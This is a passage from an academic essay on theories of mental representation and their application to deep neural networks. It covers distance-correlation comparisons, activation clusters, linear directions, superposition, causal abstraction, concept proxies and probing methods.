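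Fodor and Lepore had also argued that if each content depends on its relations to all the others, any difference between two people's thoughts will affect every thought they have. The revised proposal is open to this objection, and answering it requires a way to tell whether two spaces contain similar relations.

### Comparing distances

In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) proposed a way to compare representations in two networks, and they extended their experiments in a 2000 paper. They gave both networks the same inputs, measured the distance between every pair of hidden activation patterns within each network, and calculated the correlation between the two lists of distances. Because the method compares distances, the networks' hidden units can differ in number and in what they stand for.

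Take an invented example with three colours. Network A has two hidden units and gives red the pattern (0.1, 0.2), purple (0.4, 0.2) and green (0.4, 0.6). Network B has three and gives red (0.2, 0.1, 0.5), purple (0.3, 0.3, 0.7) and green (0.5, 0.7, 0.3). The patterns themselves cannot be matched unit by unit, but the distances can:

| Pair | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Red and purple | 0.3 | 0.3 |
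| Purple and green | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Red and green | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The correlation coefficient, r, measures how far the distances rise and fall together. For each pair, subtract the network's average distance from its distance, multiply the two results, and add up the products. Then divide by the square root of the product of the two networks' summed squared differences:

r = 0.04 / √(0.02 × 0.0867) ≈ 0.96

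Both networks put red closest to purple and furthest from green. If a third network had A's patterns with purple and green swapped, its correlation with A would be −1. Moving, rotating or reflecting all the points in a space doesn't change the correlation, because the distances stay the same. Stretching the whole space evenly doesn't change it either.

Laakso and Cottrell applied this to networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple, which gives 196,251 distances for each network. They encoded the light from each sample in several ways, which they compared to the senses of different species. Networks with the same encoding but different starting weights had correlations above 0.87. Correlations between networks with different encodings were above 0.8 for three of the encodings and somewhat lower for a fourth, which only numbered the samples in order. Townsend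 reports that in the later experiments, networks with different numbers of hidden units also agreed closely, at about 0.9, provided they had at least the three units the task required. The hidden patterns resembled the input patterns much less, so the networks had not simply copied the arrangement of their inputs.

This answers the claim that nobody could compare two such spaces. It is less clear whether it shows that the networks share contents. The method measures how similar two whole arrangements are, while Fodor and Lepore asked when two particular states have the same content, and no level of correlation marks the point where similarity becomes sameness. The researcher also has to pair up the patterns by the input that caused them. If the inputs were unknown, distances of 3, 4 and 5 could be between three colours or three towns. Distances may help to fix content, but something else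 has to connect the space with colours.

### Clusters as vehicles

In *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, Shea (2007) takes the vehicles of content to be clusters of points in a hidden layer, rather than single units or exact positions. His thesis gives the proposal in detail. After training, the points for correctly classified inputs often fall into such clusters. Shea compares a cluster to a voltage range in a computer, where any voltage from 0 to 1.4, say, counts as a 0, and an engineer describing the program can ignore the exact figure. Similarly, nearby points in a hidden layer have similar effects on the next layer. Networks with different weights and numbers of units can also have the same clusters, in the sense that the same inputs fall into them.

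Shea wanted to explain how a network can correctly classify inputs it has never received. The hidden-layer pattern produced by a new input often falls into an existing cluster, and the network then classifies the input correctly. He thinks this is unlikely to be luck, and infers that the new input shares a task-relevant property with the training inputs in that cluster. On his account, the cluster represents that the present input has this property. The property must be common to the training inputs in the cluster, distinguish them from those in other clusters, and bear on what the output layer represents.

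One of Shea's examples is NETtalk, a network that converted letters into speech sounds. Its designers specified the sounds but not the distinction between vowels and consonants, yet its hidden layer separated the two. If a new consonant produced a pattern in a vowel cluster, that state would misrepresent it as a vowel, and the output would probably be wrong too. Shea contrasts this with an unpublished project in which a network learned to pick out photographs of tanks and then failed badly on a new batch. In the original batch, the photographs with tanks had all been taken in the morning and those without tanks in the afternoon, so the network had become sensitive to the light. Under Shea's conditions, there is no reason to attribute content to its hidden states, because what it had learned did not carry over to new photographs.

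The proposal depends on the output layer already having content. In these networks, the output units stand for colours or speech sounds because the modeller trained them to, and the hidden clusters get their contents from the output units. Shea suggests that in an animal, purposes due to natural selection could give the outputs their content instead. So his early theory, like his later one, relies on a history that makes some results correct and others mistaken.

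Churchland holds that the arrangement of clusters contributes to content, as do differences in position within a category. But in Shea's theory, a cluster's relations to other clusters do not determine what it represents. The philosophers Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie agree with Churchland, holding that hidden patterns get their content from structural correspondence, which they call structural resemblance. In *Connectionism, Analogicity and Mental Content*, O'Brien (1998) argued that connectionism commits cognitive science to a resemblance theory of this kind.

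### Ramsey's challenge

All these theorists assume that hidden states represent something, and they ask what. William Ramsey questions the assumption in *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of his 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*. He compares representation to the solid spheres that were supposed to carry the stars around the earth. In Ptolemy's astronomy, the spheres explained why the stars kept their positions relative to one another as they moved. Copernicus proposed that the earth turns instead, so the spheres were no longer needed to explain this, but he and others kept them anyway. Ramsey thinks that representation helps explain the mind in theories that treat it as a symbol-using computer, but that connectionists and many neuroscientists have mostly kept the word even though it adds nothing to their explanations.

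Ramsey's test for a representation is whether a state's standing for something helps explain what it does. A purely mechanical explanation of some ability, without representations, would still need inner states that respond to particular inputs and affect what happens next. Ramsey complains that those states would count as representations by current standards, so a theory without representations has become almost inconceivable. The word "representation" often means little more than an inner or causally relevant state. He concludes that some connectionist theories misdescribe their own parts, not that the theories are false.

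Shea's clusters are fairly good candidates for passing the test, because their contents are supposed to explain success with new inputs. But it may be possible to explain that success without content. As with the rifle in Shea's later work, a critic could describe each step causally, saying that vowels produce patterns in one region and that those patterns produce certain outputs. A defender would need a reply like the one Shea later gave with his machine on a line. A distance correlation cannot provide that reply, since states that merely respond to inputs can have similar distances too.

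### Townsend's tests

The earlier theories were based on very few networks. Townsend trained several hundred small networks and measured the distances between all the patterns, between the prototypes of different categories, and between patterns in the same category.

He first trained networks to recognise people in two sets of photographs, one of 10 people and one of 15. They correctly identified between 91% and 99% of the photographs he had kept out of training. The correlations between different networks were as follows, with the smaller set of people first:

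| Distances compared | 80 hidden units | 5 to 25 hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Between all photographs | 0.94 and 0.88 | 0.83 and 0.74 |
| Between the prototypes of different people | 0.81 and 0.82 | 0.07 and 0.07 |
| Between photographs of the same person | 0.66 and 0.87 | under 0.1 and 0.23 |

The smaller networks look alike on Laakso and Cottrell's original measure, the correlation between all distances, but they differed almost completely in which people they represented as similar. The high correlation seems to arise because every accurate network puts photographs of the same person close together and photographs of different people further apart. Networks can therefore score highly on this measure just because they share categories.

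This is a problem for Churchland. The smaller networks recognised people very well without a common arrangement of prototypes, so such an arrangement does not explain their shared success, though the clusters might. The larger networks developed a common arrangement, but Townsend found it unclear whether it would match people's judgements of which faces look alike.

The colour networks gave Churchland's side more support. Townsend trained 660 networks to classify colour samples by hue, lightness or saturation. Networks trained on the same task had very similar arrangements of prototypes, with average correlations of 0.92 to 0.98. Networks with the same inputs but different tasks, compared by the distances between all patterns, had correlations of only 0.07 to 0.57. He then compared the prototypes with the Munsell system, a standard arrangement of colours based on human judgements, in which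 the hues form a circle while lightness and saturation each run along a line. The correlations ranged from 0.89 to 0.97, although training had rewarded only the right category and never a correct similarity between categories.

Townsend concludes that theories based on resemblance explain these networks more fully than theories that ignore relations between clusters. The evidence for a match is strong, but by his own account the networks do not explicitly use the relations between categories. These relations only carry information that something could extract, which he calls unexploited content. Under a theory that requires content to be used, this is not yet content. Some of the match may also come from the inputs. When he averaged the input patterns by category, their arrangement already correlated at 0.76 to 0.88 with that of the hidden prototypes. A better test would be to rearrange the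 clusters while keeping them separate and see whether performance suffered.

The cluster theory also has difficulties. Shea's diagram shows wide gaps between clusters, but in the networks Townsend plotted, the points bunched along the edges and corners of the space, sometimes with no clear gap between neighbouring categories. A network also never processes a cluster, because each input produces one particular pattern. As a remedy, Townsend suggests that every pattern in the region is a vehicle and that they all have the same content.

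O'Brien and Opie also extended their resemblance theory to the connection weights. In a network with three hidden units and three colours, they found that the weights leading into each hidden unit formed a curve much like the average spectrum of one of the colours. When Townsend tried this with five colours, only some of the curves matched in a network with five hidden units, and there was no clear match in networks with two, three, four or 25. A theory of vehicles that fits one small network may therefore fail after a minor change in design. Current proposals about the vehicles in DNNs face the same risk.

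### Theories of networks or of minds?

None of these authors set out to write a theory specific to artificial networks. Smolensky offered his account as a theory of human cognition, but at a level above neurons, and he doubted whether the models of his day were a sound basis for modelling neural computation. Churchland used networks to understand the brain, and O'Brien and Opie treat activation patterns as models of patterns of neural activity. Laakso and Cottrell open by asking how one person's mental states compare with another's, and neuroscientists now apply a similar comparison of distances to brain recordings. Ramsey's criticism applies to theories in neuroscience as well as connectionism.

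Shea comes closest to a theory for networks alone, because he starts with networks whose outputs have meanings that people assigned. But he argues that the approach extends to networks that learn without labelled examples and, through them, to some simple systems in real brains. He doesn't think it covers human concepts. He also argues that the ready-made symbols in computer programs encouraged philosophers to take the vehicles for granted and ask only how they get their content. In a network, one has to work out the vehicles and the contents together, and the same may be true of a brain.

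In *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, Shea uses networks to challenge another assumption about people. Fodor had argued that we can acquire a concept only by testing hypotheses, and that we must already have concepts to state those hypotheses. He concluded that a great many concepts must be innate. Even many of his critics assumed that the contents of earlier representations must explain how a new one develops. Shea thinks connectionism shows that this is false. For example, training can produce a cluster for vowels by adjusting weights, without the network inferring anything from what it already represented.

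A finding about networks can be a reason to change what the theory says about organisms, and the result would be a revised theory for both. The three options Coelho Mollo distinguishes leave this possibility out. The adjusted theory comes closest, but it is adjusted in order to cover networks.

Such revisions can also go against connectionism. Bowers reports that networks trained to recall one item at a time developed distributed patterns, whereas those trained to recall sequences developed units that each responded to a single item. He and his colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity that can arise when a network holds several distributed patterns at once. Suppose four words have the patterns (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1). The first two add up to (1, 1, 1, 1), but so do the last two, so the total does not identify which pair is present. Units that each stand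 for one word avoid this ambiguity. Bowers thinks the same need to keep several items distinct at once may help explain why some neurons in the cortex respond so selectively.

That last step depends on whether the network resembles the brain in the respects that matter. Connectionists built their networks as models of the mind, whereas most developers of DNNs aim for performance. Shea's points about vehicles and learning require much less resemblance. A single network that acquires a representation without inferring it from earlier ones shows that this is possible, whether or not people learn this way.

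## Present candidates for a theory made for deep networks

The connectionists built networks in order to understand minds. Many of the researchers who now write about representation in DNNs want only to understand the DNNs, so their work is the obvious place to look for a separate theory. But an account of how a network stores information may leave out what the stored information is about. Four questions help to tell the candidates apart:

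1. What is the vehicle?
2. What fixes its content?
3. Can the state be wrong?
4. Does the account rely on information and selection after all, as existing theories do?

### Directions in activation space

Interpretability researchers most often look for representations in directions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in the kind of activation space that Churchland described. The direction usually runs at an angle to the axes and so involves many units. If the hypothesis is right, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), how far an activation lies along the direction should measure how strongly the concept is present, and moving the activation along the direction should change the model's behaviour to match.

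Suppose a layer has two units and plural subjects correspond to the direction φ = (0.6, 0.8). The words "The keys to the cabinet" produce the activation h = (2, 1). Its projection onto φ is

φ · h = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2

and a positive value indicates a plural. To make the model treat the subject as singular, an experimenter could subtract 4φ, which moves the activation to (−0.4, −2.2) and the projection to −2. Whatever the layer stores at right angles to φ stays as it was.

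On the strong version of the hypothesis, all concepts are represented as directions, and an activation is approximately a sum of these directions, each multiplied by its strength. On the weak version, only some concepts are represented this way. One reason to expect directions is that the next layer begins by computing weighted sums of the activations, which amount to projections. But single units can also have a special role where a network applies a function to each unit separately, so even a linear theory may need different vehicles in different parts of one model.

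Some networks store information in other ways. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses small networks that Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat lists of symbols. A vector's direction encoded the identity of a symbol, and its order of magnitude encoded the symbol's place in the list. The same symbol in first and in third place therefore lay along a single line, and no separate direction represented "A in third place". LLMs can also have features that need at least two dimensions. This might be useful for representing the days of the week, because Monday and Sunday are neighbours on a circle but would be furthest apart on a straight line from Monday to Sunday.

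Othello-GPT, the board-game model, is a well-known counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis, but a weaker one than it first seemed. Researchers could at first recover the board from the model only with a non-linear method. A later study found directions for the squares by testing whether a piece belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black or white. So whether a vehicle looks linear can depend on the content one looks for. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no LLM in which a non-linear structure played the causal role of a concept. Barez and colleagues cite newer work on curved surfaces and on features spread over several interacting subspaces, and they treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings.

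None of this settles what a direction represents. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure whose activation predicts the presence or expression of a concept and is causally relevant to it. This definition combines an information condition with something close to a use condition, but it contains no standard of error. If the direction for plurals is also active for "the committee", the model may be making a mistake, or the direction may stand for groups in general, and the definition fits both. The phrase "presence or expression" also leaves open which of the two a direction represents. For example, researchers have found a direction that makes models refuse requests, and it could stand for the harmfulness of the request or for the refusal that should follow.

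*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) treats the dispute over linearity, which Shea's work on clusters anticipated, as a dispute about vehicles. A theory of content addresses the separate question of what makes a state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. The paper also reports David Chalmers's complaint that talk of "features" blurs the difference between objects, properties and relations, all of which a network might represent. In *Position* (2026), Joshi, Mueller and colleagues define a feature simply as a subspace, and require further evidence to establish whether the subspace means anything.

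### More features than dimensions

According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent concepts as directions that overlap slightly, which lets a layer store many more concepts than it has units. If every direction had to be at right angles to all the others, the layer could hold no more concepts than it has units.

For example, a layer with two dimensions can represent three topics by giving them directions 120 degrees apart: cooking (1, 0), chess (−0.5, 0.87) and tax (−0.5, −0.87). The layer adds up the directions of the topics a text is about. Later units read each topic by projecting the sum onto that topic's direction and setting negative results to zero.

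| Topics in the text | Activation | Cooking | Chess | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooking and chess | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooking, with chess at strength 0.4 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

With one topic the reading is perfect, and with two it is weaker but still picks out the right pair. When all three are present they cancel out, so the network represents a text about cooking, chess and tax the same way as a text about none of them. Bowers described a similar ambiguity in networks that hold several distributed patterns at once. The arrangement is still useful if such texts are rare. It also works much better in large layers, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.016 in magnitude, compared with 0.5 here.

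The example shows why superposition can make single units hard to interpret. The first unit goes up for cooking and down for both chess and tax, and the second goes up for chess and down for tax. Units that respond to several unrelated things are common in LLMs, but they don't establish superposition. Barez and colleagues point out that such units can arise even in networks with enough room to give every feature its own unit. Superposition in LLMs therefore remains a hypothesis. Designers may also be able to prevent superposition, for example by limiting how many units can be active together. A theory that took overlapping directions as its vehicles would then hold only for some designs.

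The last row of the table may be misrepresentation, depending on whether the reading is supposed to register faint traces of a topic. The text is partly about chess, but the overlap with cooking cancels the chess signal, and later units respond as they would if chess were absent. Training may have led the network to ignore faint traces because the space was more useful for something else. Superposition explains how the reading came about, but to call it wrong we also need to know its function, which the hypothesis doesn't specify.

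### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction explains more about content because it ties a state to its role in a computation. Researchers write down an algorithm that could solve a task, then check whether interventions on the network have the same effects as matching interventions on the algorithm. If they do, the researchers conclude that the network implements the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues develop this into an account of what it takes for any system, including a brain, to carry out a computation.

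Their main example is a task that psychologists use to test abstract thought in infants and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether both pairs show the same relation, either "same" or "different". The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair, stores the results as B₁ and B₂, and then checks whether they agree.

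Geiger and colleagues describe a small network, with weights set by hand, that implements this algorithm. It takes four numbers, x₁ to x₄, one for each object. The first pair feeds two hidden units, which compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are 0 if the objects are the same, and exactly one is positive if they differ, so B₁ corresponds to whether the two units are equal. Two more units do the same for the second pair and B₂. An experimenter could test the match as follows:

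1. Run the network on (1, 1, 1, 0), where the first pair matches and the second does not. The answer is no.
2. Run it on (1, 1, 0, 0), where both pairs match, and record the activity of the two units for the second pair.
3. Run the first input again, but overwrite those two units with the recorded values.
4. In the algorithm, the same swap changes B₂ from "different" to "same" and the answer to yes. The network passes if its answer also becomes yes.

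The general condition is

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where Lᵢ is the network under intervention i, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm H, and τ translates states of the network into values in the algorithm. The two sides have to agree for every intervention in a chosen set.

Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Geiger and other colleagues had earlier studied a network that learned the task, and they found no groups of units that corresponded to B₁ and B₂. They found a match only after rotating the activation space, so the vehicles were again directions rather than units.

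The account needs some content to start with, so Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and outputs already stand for something, much as Shea did with his clusters. A state between them can then mean "these two faces have the same expression" because of its causes and effects. The paper adopts three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, one of its authors: an information condition, a use condition and the possibility of misrepresentation. A causal match satisfies the first two, but the third is harder to satisfy.

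Suppose a trained network makes one mistake. A particular pair of different faces puts it into the state for "same", and it gives the wrong answer. We would like to say that it misrepresented the faces, but strictly the network doesn't implement the algorithm, because it departs from it on this input. It exactly implements an odder algorithm, whose stored result means "the same, or this particular pair", and by that algorithm it made no mistake. This is the "fly or bee" problem again. Geiger and colleagues accept that misrepresentation depends on having a reason to prefer the first algorithm, even though it describes the network less accurately. One reason they suggest is that a larger system might treat the answer as an error and tend to correct it. Another is that the first algorithm might be simpler and predict better. Correction by a larger system is close to the feedback in Shea's theory,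 so the first reason comes near to an appeal to selection.

### When any mapping counts

Once researchers may rotate the activation space before looking for a match, what else may they do to it? Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if they may apply any reversible mapping to each layer, they will always find a match. Every network then implements every algorithm for its task, given five assumptions:

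- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to line up with the steps of the algorithm.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, if every input produces a distinct pattern of activity in a layer, a sufficiently complicated mapping can act as a lookup table that relabels each pattern with the values the algorithm would have had at that point. Because every output is reachable, the table can also send each swapped state to a pattern that produces the answer the algorithm predicts. These assumptions are fairly realistic. For instance, Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer, the usual design for LLMs, almost certainly meets the second assumption before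 training, if one ignores rounding.

They also trained such mappings. In one experiment, a model is given a sentence in which Juana and Kristi found a mango and Kristi gave it to somebody, and the correct output is Juana. The algorithm under test first finds which name appears twice, then outputs the other. Non-linear mappings matched this algorithm perfectly to LLMs with random, untrained weights. They could also match it, less accurately, to two small trained models that never learned the task. In the task with two pairs, the most complex mapping reached over 80% agreement on a random network. A random network has learned nothing, so the mapping itself must have produced much of that agreement.

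Linear mappings gave more sensible results. As a larger LLM learned the task with the names, the linear match improved along with the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues say this makes linearity attractive but admit they cannot justify the preference formally, and linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the network they were supposed to describe. The dilemma in the title is that researchers may miss what a network uses if they allow only linear mappings, but they learn nothing from a match if they allow every mapping.

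Hilary Putnam and John Searle had raised a similar problem for earlier theories of computation, which let almost any object count as running almost any program. Many philosophers hoped that causal conditions would solve it. Geiger and colleagues accept the new theorem and keep their definition. They argue that the network does implement all these algorithms in a minimal sense, because each mapping gives an experimenter a way to control the network. But most of the algorithms explain very little, since a good explanation should predict how a system will handle untried inputs. For example, a child who really compares two pairs and then compares the results should still succeed when arrows replace the faces. A model that checks whether a price lies between two others should work in Turkish lira as well as in dollars.

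A lookup table gives no answers for cases it does not contain. In line with this, when Sutter and colleagues tested a mapping on names that had not occurred in its training, it failed. Generalisation is therefore a sensible test, but several explanations may pass it. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which nobody can tell apart by looking at them or weighing them. Experiments on a network likewise leave a class of explanations that agree on every test so far.

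Geiger and colleagues also suggest that the right restriction on mappings may differ greatly between biological and artificial systems. That would be a good reason to have a separate account of vehicles in DNNs, but not yet a separate account of content, because a state in either kind of system would still get its content from its role in an algorithm.

### Stand-ins for concepts

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, begins by doubting that DNNs have concepts. On his modest account, concepts are fairly stable but revisable mental representations that explain abilities such as recognition and inference, and even some animals have them. The parrot Alex, for example, could answer questions about whether unfamiliar objects differed in colour or shape, which suggests that he had concepts of these properties and could combine them. One reason for Boge's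 doubt is that people can keep enriching a concept by linking it to others, whereas standard DNN training serves a single fixed objective. Another is that there is little evidence that DNNs are conscious, and he thinks conscious imagery sometimes contributes to what a concept does, as when somebody pictures a triangle changing shape and infers something about its angles.

He proposes that DNNs have functional concept proxies instead. A state is a proxy, relative to a set of tasks T, if it plays all the same causal roles as a concept in every task in T but fails to do so in some task outside T. For example, a state in an image classifier may do everything that the concept of a dog does when a person sorts photographs, but fail to do so when the task changes slightly. A network's performance can be reason enough to posit a proxy, even if researchers cannot find an interpretable structure inside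 the network.

Under this definition, whether a network has proxies does not depend on its history. An untrained network that happened to have a trained network's weights would have the same proxies, although on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account its states would represent nothing. The definition is also not specific to DNNs. Boge accepts that an automatic door could have a proxy for a person, and that a simple statistical model could have one for socio-economic status, because people built those proxies in. He suggests that the notion might even be useful for plants. He thinks DNNs are distinctive because they develop proxies that nobody designed.

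A proxy matches the concept within T by definition, so there it goes wrong only where a person's concept would. Outside T, its failures show that it was only a proxy. If a classifier calls a coyote a dog, we can say it has no proxy for dogs in tasks that include coyotes, or we can draw T more narrowly and keep the proxy. Either way, we don't get a state that misrepresents the coyote.

Boge's account also needs a theory of human concepts to supply the content, because a state is a proxy for the concept of a dog by doing what that concept does in people. This is awkward in the cases that interest him most, where he thinks DNNs used in science may succeed by tracking features for which no scientist has a concept. He calls this the Actually Smart Hans problem, after Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's movements. A state that tracks such a feature has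 no existing concept whose role it could match. Boge could appeal to a concept that somebody might one day have, but he would then need another way to specify which one.

### Several vehicles in one transformer

Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues against looking for a single kind of vehicle in an LLM. A natural language contains words that refer to things, sentences that can be true, and ways of marking a question or a command, and the brain also seems to use several systems. A transformer, he suggests, has at least the following:

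- **Nominal representations.** A tokeniser may give each word or piece of a word a number, and nothing follows from two words having neighbouring numbers.
- **Analogue representations.** The arrangement of the vehicles mirrors an arrangement in the world, so a small disturbance to a vehicle causes only a small error in what it represents.
- **Structural representations.** The network computes with the relations between vehicles, and those relations stand for relations between things.

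Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, make structural representation possible. An attention head takes the dot product of vectors computed from two tokens, and the result determines how much information passes from one token to the other. The relation between two activations thus affects the network's later processing. Mallory contrasts this with recurrent networks, which compress the preceding text into one vector and have no operation for comparing the vectors of different words.

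This helps with a problem that the connectionists left unsolved. Townsend's small networks did not use the relations between clusters, but an attention head does use relations between activations. Williams holds that a structural correspondence can supply content only if the relations are used in this way. Mallory also distinguishes what a network stores in its weights from what its transient activations represent, and he allows a direction to count as a vehicle even though it is only an abstraction from the activity of many units.

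However, he assumes that trained networks represent something, either their training data or more general features of it. The argument from missing contact depends on whether networks represent the data or what the data are about. His account therefore relies on another theory to explain content and error.

Colin Klein also writes about format in *What do Language Models Model?* (2025), and he finds a large difference between LLMs and people. He argues that human language relies on what he calls supralinear formats for computation, whereas transformers support linear formats at best. "Linear" here describes processing, not directions in activation space. Sprevak and Fallon explain in *Intro to the Symposium* that, on Klein's view, LLMs can represent complex structures, including causal structures in the world, although their own formats are remarkably simple. If he is right, a theory of vehicles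 for people would not transfer to transformers. But a difference in format does not by itself call for a different theory of content, since a map and a list of instructions can describe the same route.

### Compression and lost evidence

In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly argues that LLMs need a theory at a level researchers have neglected. He uses David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the representations and procedures it uses to solve it, and the hardware. People who call an LLM a pattern-matching engine describe the problem it was trained on. Kelly compares this to describing a river as gravity acting on water, which is true but does not explain why rivers carve the landscapes they do. Researchers who trace particular mechanisms inside LLMs study the procedures, but in his view they have identified parts of the system without producing a theory of the whole.

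Kelly proposes that LLMs are systems of "representational compression". Training compresses an enormous amount of text and keeps the statistical structure that recurs across it, but not the links between particular statements and the evidence for them. An LLM can therefore write a claim followed by a reference in scholarly form, even though the reference played no part in producing the claim.

This loss matters for how far readers should trust what an LLM writes, but it has less to do with what its states represent. Most people have forgotten where they learned that uranium is radioactive, but their thoughts are still about uranium. Kelly cites directions and superposition as evidence that LLMs have a rich internal organisation, but compression alone does not determine which states are vehicles, what they stand for or when they are wrong. He acknowledges that the theory is incomplete. He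 follows the example of Sadi Carnot, who worked out what a theory of heat engines would have to explain before statistical mechanics existed.

### Describing networks without representations

If theories of content cause so much trouble, perhaps DNNs do not need one. Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023), in *Rejecting Cognitivism*, argue that researchers have applied to DNNs an idea that belongs to conventional computing, where somebody decides what each symbol stands for. In a DNN, people assign meanings only to the inputs and outputs, and the network learns its task anyway. One could conclude that computation is possible without representation, but most researchers suppose that the network has learned its own symbols.

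Beckmann and colleagues propose computational phenomenology as an alternative. It brings together the workings of computational models and careful first-person descriptions of experience, and sets aside for now what happens in the brain. They are not surprised that nobody can break a DNN's processing down into clear steps, because much of our own thinking is opaque to us too.

An engineer might object that representations are plainly useful, since people routinely build new systems on a trained network's activations. Beckmann and colleagues reply that such activations correspond to one image or text rather than to a general property, and that the engineer chooses them, so they are representations for the engineer. They add that nobody could perfectly recover the original from the activations alone. This last point looks doubtful for text. If different inputs always produce different activations,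 as the triviality theorem's second assumption states, recovery is possible in principle, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that the assumption nearly holds in practice. But recovery would not support the engineer's objection much, because activations that preserve the whole input carry information about everything in it, including a great deal that the network never uses.

The argument is strongest against the view that networks contain symbols like those of a computer program. Smolensky, Churchland and Shea also rejected that view but still thought that hidden states have content. To show that content is dispensable, one would have to explain without it why networks succeed with new inputs, and give up the distinction between a model that misrepresents the subject of a sentence and one that goes wrong at a later step. Coelho Mollo's three options all assume that DNNs need some theory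 of representation, so the proposal to do without content is an alternative to all of them.

### Theories of vehicles and theories of content

Other recent work mostly adapts ideas from elsewhere, as Williams does with structural correspondence. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) addresses the problem of the frog and the bee, and favours Shea's answer because the functions in his theory need not come from evolution. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) uses the philosophy of science to classify the representations in networks, for example by whether a network discovers structure in the world or constructs features that are merely useful. If networks discover structure, different designs should converge on the same one. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant uses "represent" in a different sense. He argues that an LLM as a whole represents a class of appropriate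 linguistic productions, roughly as a scientific model represents its target, and that the LLM's makers have constructed this class.

The most ambitious theory made expressly for DNNs is the "learning mechanics" that Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) propose in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. It is meant to be a mathematical theory that predicts the course of training, the final weights and the statistics of hidden representations, with predictions that simple experiments can check. These are representations in the loose machine-learning sense, and the theory does not address content. It could still be useful to philosophers, because a good theory of training might show whether preference training gives existing states new functions.

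The main candidates compare as follows:

| Account | Vehicle | What fixes content | Can the state be wrong? | Information or selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear representation | A direction | Correlation and effect on behaviour | No standard given | Information |
| Superposition | Overlapping directions | Not addressed | No standard given | Neither |
| Causal abstraction | Whatever matches a variable in an algorithm | Role in the algorithm, given meaningful inputs and outputs | Yes, if one algorithm has priority | Information; selection optional |
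| Functional concept proxies | Anything with the right causal roles | The human concept it stands in for | Only where the concept would be | Information |
| Mallory's pluralism | Several kinds | Assumed | Not addressed | Assumes training produces content |
| Representational compression | Not specified | Not addressed | Concerns outputs only | Information |
| Computational phenomenology | None | No content | No | Neither |

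Only causal abstraction and Boge's proxies come close to being theories of content, and neither is a separate theory for DNNs. Geiger and colleagues intend their account to cover people as well, and Boge takes his contents from human concepts.

Using prediction instead of selection to complete causal abstraction accounts for isolated errors, such as the one pair of faces, but not for systematic ones. On this approach, a state has whatever content it has in the simplest algorithm that predicts the system's behaviour with new inputs, and a departure from that algorithm is an error. Suppose a model always matches the verb to the nearest noun. The simplest algorithm that predicts its answers checks whether the nearest noun is plural, so the model's internal state counts as correct every time, even when it writes "The key to the cabinets are". A frog's state would also count as correct when it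 snaps at a bee, because that behaviour is just as predictable.

A theory can count these as errors only if it includes some fact about what the state is supposed to do. In a DNN, the obvious source of that fact is training, which penalised the wrong verb. But a theory that adds training for this purpose is an adjusted version of the existing theories, with a better account of vehicles. Coelho Mollo warned that the search for a separate theory might end this way.

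## What probing and intervention experiments show about internal states

Any theory on which DNNs have representations, whether it adapts an existing theory or is specific to DNNs, needs evidence about what information their internal states carry and how later processing depends on those states. Most of this evidence comes from probes, which test what information can be read from a network's activations, and from interventions, which test how changing the activations affects the output.

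### How the two methods work

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an LLM's middle layers carry information about whether a subject is plural. She runs the model on a thousand sentences, stops each one just before the verb, and records the activations in one layer. She labels each recording "singular" or "plural" and, without changing the LLM's weights, trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label. She then tests the probe on recordings from new sentences.

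Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, connects the probe's score with mutual information. The probe gives each recording a probability of being plural. Its loss, L, is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right label. On average, this loss cannot be lower than the uncertainty about the label, Z, that remains when one knows the activation, h. So

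I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h) ≥ H(Z) − L

If half the sentences have plural subjects, the entropy H(Z) of grammatical number is 1 bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.3 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits of information about it. A high loss shows much less, because the information may be missing or the probe may have been too simple to find it.

A low loss can also mislead, because a complicated probe may compute something the network never does. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares this to a scavenger hunt. If a clever friend can follow the clues, I still might not be able to, but if a child can, I surely can too. Researchers therefore prefer small and usually linear probes. They may also train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights for comparison, because some information about the input survives even random processing.

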